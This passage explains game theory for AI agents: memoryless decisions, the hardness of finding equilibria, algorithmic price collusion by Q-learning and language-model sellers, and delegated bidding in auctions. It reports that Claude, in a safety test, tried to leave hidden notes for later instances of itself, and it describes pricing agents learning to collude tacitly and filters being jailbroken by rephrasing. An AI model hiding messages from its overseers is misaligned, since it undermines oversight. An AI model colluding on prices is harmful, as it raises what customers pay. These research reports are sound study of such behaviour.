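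Suppose the driver had planned always to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he is equally likely to be at either one, so turning off seems worth 2 on average, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. But he would reason the same way at the first exit, turn off there and get 0. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that he controls only his choice at the present exit and should take his behaviour at the other as given. If he plans to drive on with probability two thirds at each exit, three fifths of his arrivals are at the first. Turning off and driving on are then both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

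An AI agent is in the driver's position if its owner restarts it for each decision with no record of earlier ones. Identical copies of an agent are in the same position if none of them can tell which copy it is. The designer chooses one rule for all of these decisions, and the best rule may be to choose at random, with set probabilities. The agent may also get around the problem by leaving itself a record, just as the driver would get home every time if he could scratch a mark on the first sign. Hadfield and Koh report that in a safety test, Anthropic's model Claude tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself because it expected to lose its memory.

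Forgetting can also be an advantage against other players. If a supplier's agent deletes every threatening offer unread, a customer who knows this gains nothing by making one.

### Whether machines can find an equilibrium

John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but he did not show how to find one quickly. A simple method for two players is to guess which actions each of them uses and solve the resulting equations. There are about a million combinations to try if each player has 10 actions, and more than $10^{30}$ if each has 50.

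There are clever methods for finding a Nash equilibrium, but no known method is fast for every game. In the mid-2000s, computer scientists proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a path has to end somewhere. For example, suppose a network consists of one-way paths that never branch or merge. The problem is to start at the beginning of one path and find any other endpoint, but the network may have more points than a computer could ever visit. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

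This result still stands because it doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. It shows that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, but it doesn't show that PPAD problems are hard. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve, and Nash equilibria would be easy to find. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

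Other results did rest on an unproved hypothesis, which has turned out to be false. They concern approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. The best known method for two players with $n$ actions each takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 1,000 actions. Researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that no method could do much better. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cm}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $m$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them.

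In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps in OpenAI's method grows as:

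$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The bound on finding an approximate equilibrium with a good total payoff for the players loses its support most directly. Its proof showed that a fast method for finding one would solve 3-SAT in roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, which the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) ruled out. But OpenAI's method is much slower than that. With a million variables, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is $2^{1{,}000}$, while Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Assuming that 3-SAT can't be solved in about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps is therefore still enough to rule out a fast method for finding these equilibria.

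The bound for finding any approximate equilibrium in a two-player game assumed a related hypothesis about PPAD. Researchers usually state that hypothesis loosely enough to allow for a saving as small as OpenAI's, so that saving does not appear to refute it. As Computational Complexity stresses, a result that assumed the false hypothesis may still be true.

Some kinds of games have become easier to solve. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists new methods that solve stochastic games, in which chance helps decide what happens next, in far fewer than exponentially many steps. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, were already easy to solve when small and manageable when quite large. The hardness results all concern the worst case; a game between two firms with a simple demand curve, for example, can be solved by hand.

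Learning does not avoid this difficulty. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard family of no-regret methods can take exponential time to reach a Nash equilibrium, even in two-player potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever either player improves her payoff. Asking less of the players may not help either. *The computational intractability of not worst-responding* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an outcome in which each player merely avoids her worst reply to the others is as intractable as finding an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

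Machines can quickly find a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. A traffic light is such a signal, since a driver with a green light expects the others to stop. No-regret learners approach a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. In a large and unfamiliar game, economists therefore have more reason to expect learning machines to reach this weaker equilibrium than a Nash equilibrium.

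## Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Rival sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, which economists call tacit collusion. Competition authorities have mostly tolerated it, partly because they thought people rarely succeeded at it. In experiments, learning programs that set prices often collude this way, or at least do something that looks very similar.

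### Collusion and merely high prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple market that later experiments have copied. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make, and customers may also buy nothing. If the firms met only once, both would charge about 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The table shows the profits per period with 100 potential customers.

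| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If firm 2 never reacts to a price cut, firm 1 should undercut it in every period and earn 41 each time. Two firms that both charge 1.92 are therefore making a mistake if neither would react to a cut. But if a cut leads to one period of competitive prices, firm 1 earns 41 + 22 = 63 over the two periods, less than the 68 it would have earned by keeping its price at 1.92.

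Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. They point to a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, whose learning programs restricted output and so raised prices. The programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Programs like that can't punish anyone, so they had probably just learned badly.

### How Q-learning works

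The programs in both studies used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, a situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In every period the program does the following:

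1. It finds the row for the last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It collects its profit and sees what the rival charged.
4. It corrects the one entry it has just used.

The correction is:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the old situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit and $s'$ the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far new experience moves the entry, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. Suppose an entry is 600, the profit is 32, and the highest entry in the row for $s'$ is 620. If $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.95, the entry rises to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 620), or about 603.

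The random choices, called exploration, are frequent at first and gradually stop. The program starts with no information about demand or its rival, and it has no instructions to collude.

### What the programs learned

To measure the results, Calvano and colleagues calculated what share of the possible extra profit the firms obtained:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\pi$ is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled, $\pi^N$ the profit in the one-period Nash equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. The measure is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting examined most closely it was 85%, which means a profit of about 32 in the market above.

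To test whether the programs punished price cuts, the researchers let them settle and then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. In one common case, both programs had been charging 1.78, and the rival responded to the cut by lowering its price to about 1.54. The program forced to cut also kept its price down in the next period, as if it had learned that its rival would respond this way. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

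The most telling evidence is that after a small price cut, both prices fell further than the cut itself, which they wouldn't do if they were just returning to a resting point. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also came much closer to competing, with $\Delta$ at 16% when $\delta$ was 0.35.

With middling settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to learn all this, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. They began to raise prices much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But such training transfers poorly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with unfamiliar partners, $\Delta$ dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

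### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations' prices are public and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather (Clark and Ershov, 2023). About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

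Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. A station was more likely to adopt the software if its brand was adopting it widely, so the researchers used adoption across the brand to isolate the software's effect.

Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely forecast demand better, it should have helped isolated stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it. Clark and Ershov put the average rise at roughly 15%, and almost 40% where all the stations had adopted. The Marketing Science Institute gave 30% instead of almost 40% when it announced a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024), so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

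Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that knows its rival will match any cut within minutes has little to gain from cutting, though a driver might mistake the quick matching for fierce competition.

Nobody outside the firms saw the programs, so the study can't show that they independently learned to collude. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Some rivals may therefore have used the same program.

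### Sellers that run on language models

A language model does not need a long training period in the market, which is one of the main practical obstacles to using Q-learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next decision. The copies were instructed to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies, with no mention of collusion. They could communicate only through their prices.

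Prices ended up well above 1.47, by an amount that depended on small differences in the instructions. One version repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, which gave GPT-4 no new information, as the researchers confirmed by asking it. Sellers with the first version earned close to monopoly profits, while those with the second earned only about 55% of the possible extra profit.

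Part of the explanation is in the notes, where sellers with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while inserting a plan to undercut lowered them by 0.038.

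Fish and colleagues consider the sellers' behaviour consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment they measured was mild. With the first version of the instructions, a seller cut its price by about 1 cent after its rival had cut by 10. At that rate, if a firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would cut by less than 3 cents in the next period, far too little to make the move unprofitable. When sellers with different versions of the instructions competed in one market, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. The models may therefore have kept prices high to avoid a price war that wouldn't have happened. However, the 1-cent figure is an average over ordinary price movements, and a large cut might draw a harsher response.

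Telling the sellers to be impatient hardly changed their prices. Theory predicts lower prices when firms care less about the future, so Fish and colleagues changed the second version to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before the change. Concern about price wars appeared more often in the sellers' notes, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

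In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers earned about 43% of the possible extra profit. The newer model colluded less than GPT-4 had but was still far from competing.

More sellers usually means lower prices. The table shows Calvano and colleagues' results beside those of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which tested language models told to be patient. The columns use different measures, so only the trends are comparable.

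| Number of sellers | Q-learning: share of possible extra profit | Language models: price above the one-period Nash level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | Not reported | 3% |

Three language models reached higher prices than two did, but took longer to do so. Mixing methods hindered collusion. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods because the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the language model's cooperative signals.

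The information that sellers receive also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some set-ups led to near-monopoly prices and others to the one-period Nash equilibrium. The competitive set-ups gave the models summaries of past prices and showed them rivals' prices. This is some evidence against the usual view that visible prices help sellers to collude, though the summaries may have had more effect than the visibility.

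### Punishment or poor learning?

Economists disagree about why learning programs end up with high prices. Calvano and colleagues' experiments with forced price cuts suggest that the programs really do punish rivals for undercutting them. Hadfield and Koh describe two studies that suggest the high prices come from faults in learning instead. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) suggested that programs collude because they explore too little, and found that forcing them to explore more moved prices towards the competitive level.

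Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2024) studied programs that trade securities, which can become permanently too cautious after early bad luck. Suppose a large order earns 8 on average, but the market can push the result up or down by 20, while a small order always earns 5. If the first few large orders lose money, their entry in the program's table falls below 5. The program then stops placing large orders, so the entry is never corrected. After a lucky start, the program keeps placing large orders until the entry falls back to about 8. When the programs are all too cautious, they compete less with one another, and all of them profit.

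The experiment with forced exploration doesn't settle the matter, because prices could fall under either explanation. A program that keeps trying lower prices may discover that its old price was a mistake, or it may keep breaking a tacit deal that was working. Calvano and colleagues found evidence against the idea of too little exploration: extra profits tended to be largest when programs explored extensively and learned slowly, up to a point. Each program's strategy was also close to the best reply to its rivals', typically giving up less than 0.5% of its profits. Each explanation is probably right for some programs, and a researcher has to force a price cut to tell which applies.

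If pricing programs punish undercutting, better software won't bring prices down and may help sellers collude sooner. A competition authority could obtain the programs, force price cuts in a simulation and ban programs that retaliate. It would have to define retaliation carefully, because a shop that matches a rival's sale may simply be competing.

If the programs have learned badly, a test for retaliation would find none, although customers pay just as much. But the high prices might not last. An owner who installed a better program could undercut her rival and raise her profit from 34 to 41, until her rival did the same. The two owners might prefer to keep their crude programs, but they would then need a tacit agreement between themselves.

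### Learning to bid low

Bidders can also gain by competing less, and whether they learn to do so depends heavily on the market's rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had Q-learning programs bid against each other repeatedly. The programs learned to bid well below the object's value in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, which follow Vickrey's rule.

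Suppose an object is worth 10 to each of two bidders, who must bid in whole numbers, and both are bidding 2. Each wins half the time and earns 4 on average. In a first-price auction, a bidder who switches to 3 always wins and earns 7, while one who switches to 9 earns only 1. The programs therefore learn to outbid each other by a single step. Once their bids are high, they have little profit left to lose, and random experiments can take both back to low bids.

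In a second-price auction, a bidder pays 2 and earns 8 whether it switches to 3, 9 or 10. A high bid earns as much against a low-bidding rival as a bid just above the rival's, and it also wins against higher bids. So nothing draws the programs back towards low bids.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving advertisers this information when it adopted first-price auctions. Fish and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 in auctions where the object was worth the same to both bidders. When the instructions stressed the savings from low bids, each bidder still earned an average of 11.5% of the object's value. This fell to 0.6% when the instructions stressed that high bids win more often.

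### Which equilibrium the machines choose

Game theory predicts a single price, 1.47, in a one-period market. In a repeated market, if the firms are patient enough, any common price from 1.47 to 1.92 can be an equilibrium, because each firm can threaten to return to 1.47 for good if the other undercuts it. The theory doesn't predict which of these prices they will reach. Among learning machines, that depends on the learning rule and on chance events in their shared history.

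Calvano and colleagues ran one setting 1,000 times with identical firms and rules, so the sessions differed only by chance. In just over a quarter of them, both firms settled on the same constant price. In more than a third, they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest, prices moved in cycles. When one firm had lower costs, the higher-cost firm got a disproportionate share of the gains from collusion, an outcome that does not maximise the firms' joint profit.

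Learning also rules out some equilibria that theorists rely on. Many textbooks include the threat to compete forever after a single price cut, and Bill and Rose used a version of it, but none of Calvano and colleagues' programs learned it. While programs are still exploring, one will soon cut its price at random, and the threat would then trap both in a long price war. The strategies that survived return to high prices some time after a cut.

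Some outcomes weren't equilibria. Each program's behaviour was exactly the best reply to the other's in only about half of the sessions, although most of the losses from not playing the best reply were tiny. An economist who wants to predict prices in such a market therefore needs to know how the sellers learn, as well as their costs and customers. If the sellers use language models, she also needs to know how the models' instructions are worded. The learning rule becomes a choice in the meta-game, since a firm can pick a program for its effect on a rival's program.

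### What the law reaches

Competition law deals more easily with shared software than with programs that learn separately. If rivals give private data to one supplier whose program recommends prices to all of them, the supplier can coordinate them as the organiser of a cartel would. Lawsuits accuse RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of doing this. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 such suits in 2022 and 2023. The US Justice Department also sued in 2024, and in November 2025 it announced a proposed settlement that would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. Any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old.

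California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, also targets shared software. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff's initial complaint doesn't need to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. It is less clear whether the definition covers two shops that happen to use the same language model and show it each other's public prices.

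Neither measure directly addresses separate programs that learn to keep prices high. These programs need only price data, unlike those that cooperate by reading each other's code. Clark and Ershov explain that in most jurisdictions a firm can independently adopt pricing software without breaking competition law, because the law focuses on communication between competitors. In 2018 Germany's Monopoly Commission suggested that, if evidence of harm emerged, the law could require firms to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement and could extend liability to software suppliers.

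Enforcers have begun to reject ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a seller who wants to comply can't rely on the model's own answer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

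## Truthful mechanisms when a delegate stands between the person and the rules

Under a truthful mechanism, whoever reports to the mechanism does best by reporting honestly. A bidder who uses an AI agent tells the agent what the object is worth to her, and the agent decides what to bid. In Vickrey's auction, a bidder with a value of 100 dollars does best if her agent bids 100 dollars. Whether she should tell the agent her true value depends on how the agent will use it.

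The proof of the revelation principle already uses a delegate, a mediator that bids half of each reported value in a first-price auction. Because this mediator exists only in the proof, the theorist can design it to suit the bidders. A real delegate comes from a supplier and may turn reports into bids in a way that suits its user less well.

### What a person can gain by misleading her delegate

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, treats a delegate as a fixed rule $\pi$ that turns any report $r$ into an action $\pi(r)$, such as a bid. Let $U(a, t)$ be the expected payoff from action $a$ to a person whose true information is $t$, given how everyone else plays. The most she can gain by misreporting is:

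$$G(t) = \max_r U(\pi(r), t) - U(\pi(t), t)$$

Now let $A$ be the set of actions that some report would make the delegate take. Dube compares the delegate's action after an honest report with the best action in this set, and calls the gap the within-range regret:

$$W(t) = \max_{a \in A} U(a, t) - U(\pi(t), t)$$

The two quantities are always equal. Every report $r$ leads to an action $\pi(r)$ in $A$, and every action in $A$ results from some report, so choosing a report amounts to choosing an action from $A$. A person should therefore be honest if her delegate answers an honest report with the best action any report could produce, and otherwise she can gain by lying.

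The proof is short because the identity is close to a restatement, and Dube presents it as a generalisation of earlier results about auctions. The identity is useful because it separates a person's reason to lie from the quality of her delegate. A useless delegate that bids 10 dollars whatever she reports gives her no reason to lie, because lying can't change the bid. In 58% of the 60,000 games that Dube generated at random, lying could recover only part, or none, of the payoff she lost through her delegate's poor play.

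### One delegate in two auctions

Suppose an object is worth $80 to a bidder, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Her delegate bids whatever value she reports. In a second-price auction she should report $80, because no other report earns her more. In a first-price auction an honest report earns her nothing, since she pays $80 whenever she wins. If she reports $40, she wins 40% of the time and gains $40 each time, for an average gain of $16 per auction.

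If the rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a bid of $b$ on an object worth $v$ earns $(v - b)\,b$ on average. This is highest when $b$ is $v/2$, so reporting $v/2$ instead of $v$ gains the bidder $v^2/4$ on average.

The advice reverses when the delegate bids half of the reported value, as the mediator does. The table shows what the bidder with a value of 80 dollars should tell each delegate, and how much she gains compared with reporting honestly.

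| Delegate's rule | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Bids the reported value | Report 40, gain 16 | Report 80, no gain from lying |
| Bids half of the reported value | Report 80, no gain from lying | Report 160, gain 8 |

The second-price rule makes honesty a dominant strategy for a person who bids for herself, but not for a person who bids through the wrong delegate.

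### Delegates that learn from experience

Many bidding programs adjust their bids to past results. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, cite data suggesting that bids in advertising auctions largely fit no-regret learning. They found that when all bidders use no-regret agents, a user's dominant strategy in a first-price auction is to report her true value to her agent, while in a second-price auction she may gain by misreporting it. The reverse holds for a delegate that simply bids the reported value.

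Suppose two users report values of 80 and 60 dollars, and their agents meet in a long series of first-price auctions. Whenever the agent with the lower value loses at a price below 60, it learns that a slightly higher bid would have won at a profit. The other agent must outbid it to keep winning, so the bids climb until the agent with the higher value wins at about 60. The winning user therefore pays roughly what the other user reported. Her own report affects whether she wins but hardly affects the price, so honesty is best for the same reason as in Vickrey's auction.

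Suppose an agent in a second-price auction values the item at 60 dollars but always loses to a rival who bids more. It earns nothing whether it bids 5 or 55. Vickrey showed that bidding 60 is never worse than bidding 5, but an agent that learns from its own results has no reason to prefer either. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) describes such an agent as bidding at random between zero and its value. The winner pays the agent's bid, so the price averages about 30 dollars instead of 60.

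The user with the lower value can exploit this. If she reports 100, her agent starts to win, and her rival's agent, which was told 80, becomes the one that bids at random. She then pays about 40 dollars on average for an object worth 60 to her, so she gains about 20 dollars, compared with nothing when she reported honestly. Her rival can respond by exaggerating too. As with the two firms that understated their costs, each agent does well against the bids it faces, but the user's report changes those bids.

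Bids depend on how the agents learn as well as on the auction format. In first-price auctions, Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning programs settled on low bids, whereas the bids of no-regret agents climb. One likely reason is that the no-regret agents have more information, since every agent in Kolumbus and Nisan's general model sees what all the others did after each round. The Q-learning programs also competed harder once they could see the lowest bid that would have won.

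### What advertisers should tell their autobidders

An autobidder that takes a budget and a target may also maximize something other than the advertiser's profit. Suppose one advertising slot is worth 10 dollars to her and costs 2, and another is worth 4 and costs 6. Her autobidder buys as much value as it can, provided that it gets at least one dollar of value for each dollar it spends. It buys both slots, because together they are worth 14 dollars and cost 8, so the surplus on the first covers the loss on the second. She makes 6 dollars, but would have made 8 from the first slot alone.

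If she claims to need two dollars of value for each dollar spent, the autobidder can afford only the first slot, and she makes 8 dollars. She gains by misstating her target even if the prices come from second-price auctions. In Dube's terms, her autobidder is not loyal, because it doesn't choose the available action that is best for her. Dube cites a 2023 paper in which Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth showed that advertisers can gain by misstating their limits to their own autobidders under both first-price and second-price rules.

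The platform that sells ad slots often supplies the autobidder too, and it earns more when advertisers spend more. Kolumbus and Nisan expect other companies to offer better autobidders if a platform's own serves advertisers badly. But an advertiser can switch for this reason only if she can tell that her autobidder is disloyal, and Dube regards certifying a delegate's loyalty as an unsolved problem.

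### Limits that reward exaggeration

Platforms and suppliers also put limits on delegates, such as bid caps or filters on what a language model may write. In one of Dube's examples, a prudence rule caps each bid at 40% of the reported value, although the ideal bid is 50% of the true value. The user can undo the cap by multiplying her report by 50/40, or 1.25. If everyone does this, the rule changes what people tell their delegates but not the bids.

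Dube proves that such a limit can't have all of the following properties:

- It binds, meaning that an honest report no longer produces the user's best action.
- It keeps honesty optimal.
- It leaves her best action within reach of some report.

The proof assumes she has a single best action. If that action is still available and honesty is optimal, an honest report must produce it, in which case the limit doesn't bind.

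The table shows the effect of different caps when a bidder with a value of 80 dollars uses a delegate that bids half of the reported value in the first-price auction.

| Cap on the bid | Bid after an honest report | Expected profit | Best report | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the report | 40 | 16.00 | 80 | 16.00 |
| 40% of the report | 32 | 15.36 | 100 | 16.00 |
| 30 dollars | 30 | 15.00 | 80 | 15.00 |

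The 60% cap never binds. The 40% cap costs an honest bidder 64 cents, which she can recover by exaggerating. The fixed cap costs her a dollar, but she can't recover it by changing her report, so she has no reason to lie. A designer who wants a limit to constrain well-informed users therefore has to make some outcomes unavailable whatever they report.

A limit can also hurt people when everyone's delegate has it. Dube imagines two hunters who each earn 3 by hunting hare, 4 if both hunt stag, and nothing by hunting stag alone. If both are barred from hunting stag, they earn 6 between them instead of the 8 they could earn by hunting it together. Yet the rule seems harmless to a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal, because she expects only 2 from hunting stag.

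Dube extends the argument to the safety training and filters of language models. A filter that blocks a model's chosen answer but lets the same content through under another wording rewards users for rephrasing, which is one reason people try to jailbreak models. A model that picks the best answer from those allowed gives an honest user no such incentive. This is an interpretation of the theorem, and even a user who would gain from a misleading request may not find one that works.

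To test the argument on real models, Dube had 25 of them bid for a client in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. The models were to maximise the client's expected profit. Dube then cut each bid above 40 by 60% of the excess, without the models' knowledge. When the object was worth 200 and the client said so, a typical model bid 100, which the cut reduced to 64, for an expected profit of 29. If the client instead claimed that the same object was worth 375, the bid after the cut was about 99 and the expected profit was 33.

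Clients gained by exaggerating their values with every model. Seventeen of the 25 models always bid half of the reported value, up to a maximum of 300, and their clients did best when they overstated their values by 76% on average. Because Dube chose the cap, these results are little guide to how often the problem arises in practice. They do confirm that most of the models bid as theory recommends, and that clients then have a reason to lie when there is a cap the models don't know about.

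Making the limit part of the model's choice usually helped. When Dube offered five models a menu of four allowed bids, four picked the best one, so their clients had no reason to lie. GPT-4o bid too high. Explaining the cap's formula worked less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted for the cap almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected and served an honest client worse than before.

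### How AI agents bid in truthful auctions

Even a loyal delegate has to work out what the rules reward. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two models under a generalised form of Vickrey's rule. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so only 3.3% of the time, though its bids were close to its value. The object always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the second model's errors did not harm the allocation.

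*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader comparison, covering five models in seven kinds of auction. It measures error as the average distance between actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. If the correct bid is always 50 and the actual bids are 45, the error is 10%. It estimates the same figure for people from published experiments. When each bidder knew her own value, people's error was about 5.6% in second-price auctions and 24.8% in first-price auctions, where they have to work out how far below their value to bid.

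GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions. But in second-price auctions, where people tend to bid too much, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too little. The small model Llama 3 8B made errors several times larger than people's. GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes whenever the bidders' values were private.

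All five models did worse in first-price auctions when the object had the same unknown value to everyone. Each bidder then has only an estimate of that value, and the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated it the most, a problem known as the winner's curse. The models also responded to closing rules much as people on eBay and Amazon had. With a fixed deadline, 63% of decisive bids came in the last scheduled period, compared with 7% when a late bid extended the auction.

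Shah and colleagues studied whether models can stand in for people when a designer tests new rules. GPT-5 mini was less useful for this than GPT-4o because it made too few mistakes. Someone choosing a delegate for a second-price auction would prefer GPT-5 mini for the same reason.

### Whether rules made simple for people help machines

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for why people play some truthful mechanisms better than others. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant could first lie, the worst outcome she could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best she could get by lying.

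Vickrey's sealed-bid auction fails this test. For a bidder with a value of 100 dollars, the worst outcome from bidding 100 is a profit of zero. The best outcome from bidding 70 is a profit of 100, if nobody else bids. A bid of 100 would earn as much in that case, but she can only see this by comparing the two bids separately for each combination of bids her rivals might make.

An ascending clock auction has the same winner and price but passes the test. The price rises step by step, each bidder either stays or leaves, and the last one left pays the price at which the previous one left. A bidder who values the item at 100 earns nothing by leaving at 60, and she can't lose money by staying until 100. Above 100, she would lose money if she won. She never has to think about the other bidders. In the human experiments that Shah and colleagues used, the average error was 9.3% with sealed bids,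 5.8% with a clock auction that didn't show when others left, and 3.5% with one that did.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether the clock also helps machines. Three copies of a model bid against each other, with values drawn at random from 0 to 49 dollars. The clock didn't reveal when other bidders dropped out. The table shows the average difference between a model's bid and its value, in dollars.

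| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and these plans suggest where the errors came from. The most common plan in the sealed second-price auction was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction the winner pays the highest rival bid, so bidding lower doesn't increase the margin. This strategy appeared in 66% of GPT-4o's plans for first-price auctions and 68% of its plans for second-price auctions, so the model was apparently using the same strategy in both.

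Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve sealed bids by changing the explanation. One version described what happens if the bid wins or loses, and stated that the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. This reduced the average size of the error from 3.20 to 1.29 dollars. A short statement of the same point reduced it to 1.95. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would do raised the error from 3.16 to 3.93 dollars. The evidence for the two improvements is moderate, because they pass the usual statistical test as planned comparisons but not after correction for all 20 changes the researchers tried.

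The models' plans did not reliably show whether an explanation had worked. After the short statement, the bids improved, but none of the 600 plans repeated its point. When the researchers instead asked the models to consider the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. A principal who wants to know whether her agent understands an auction should therefore check its bids before the reasons it gives for them.

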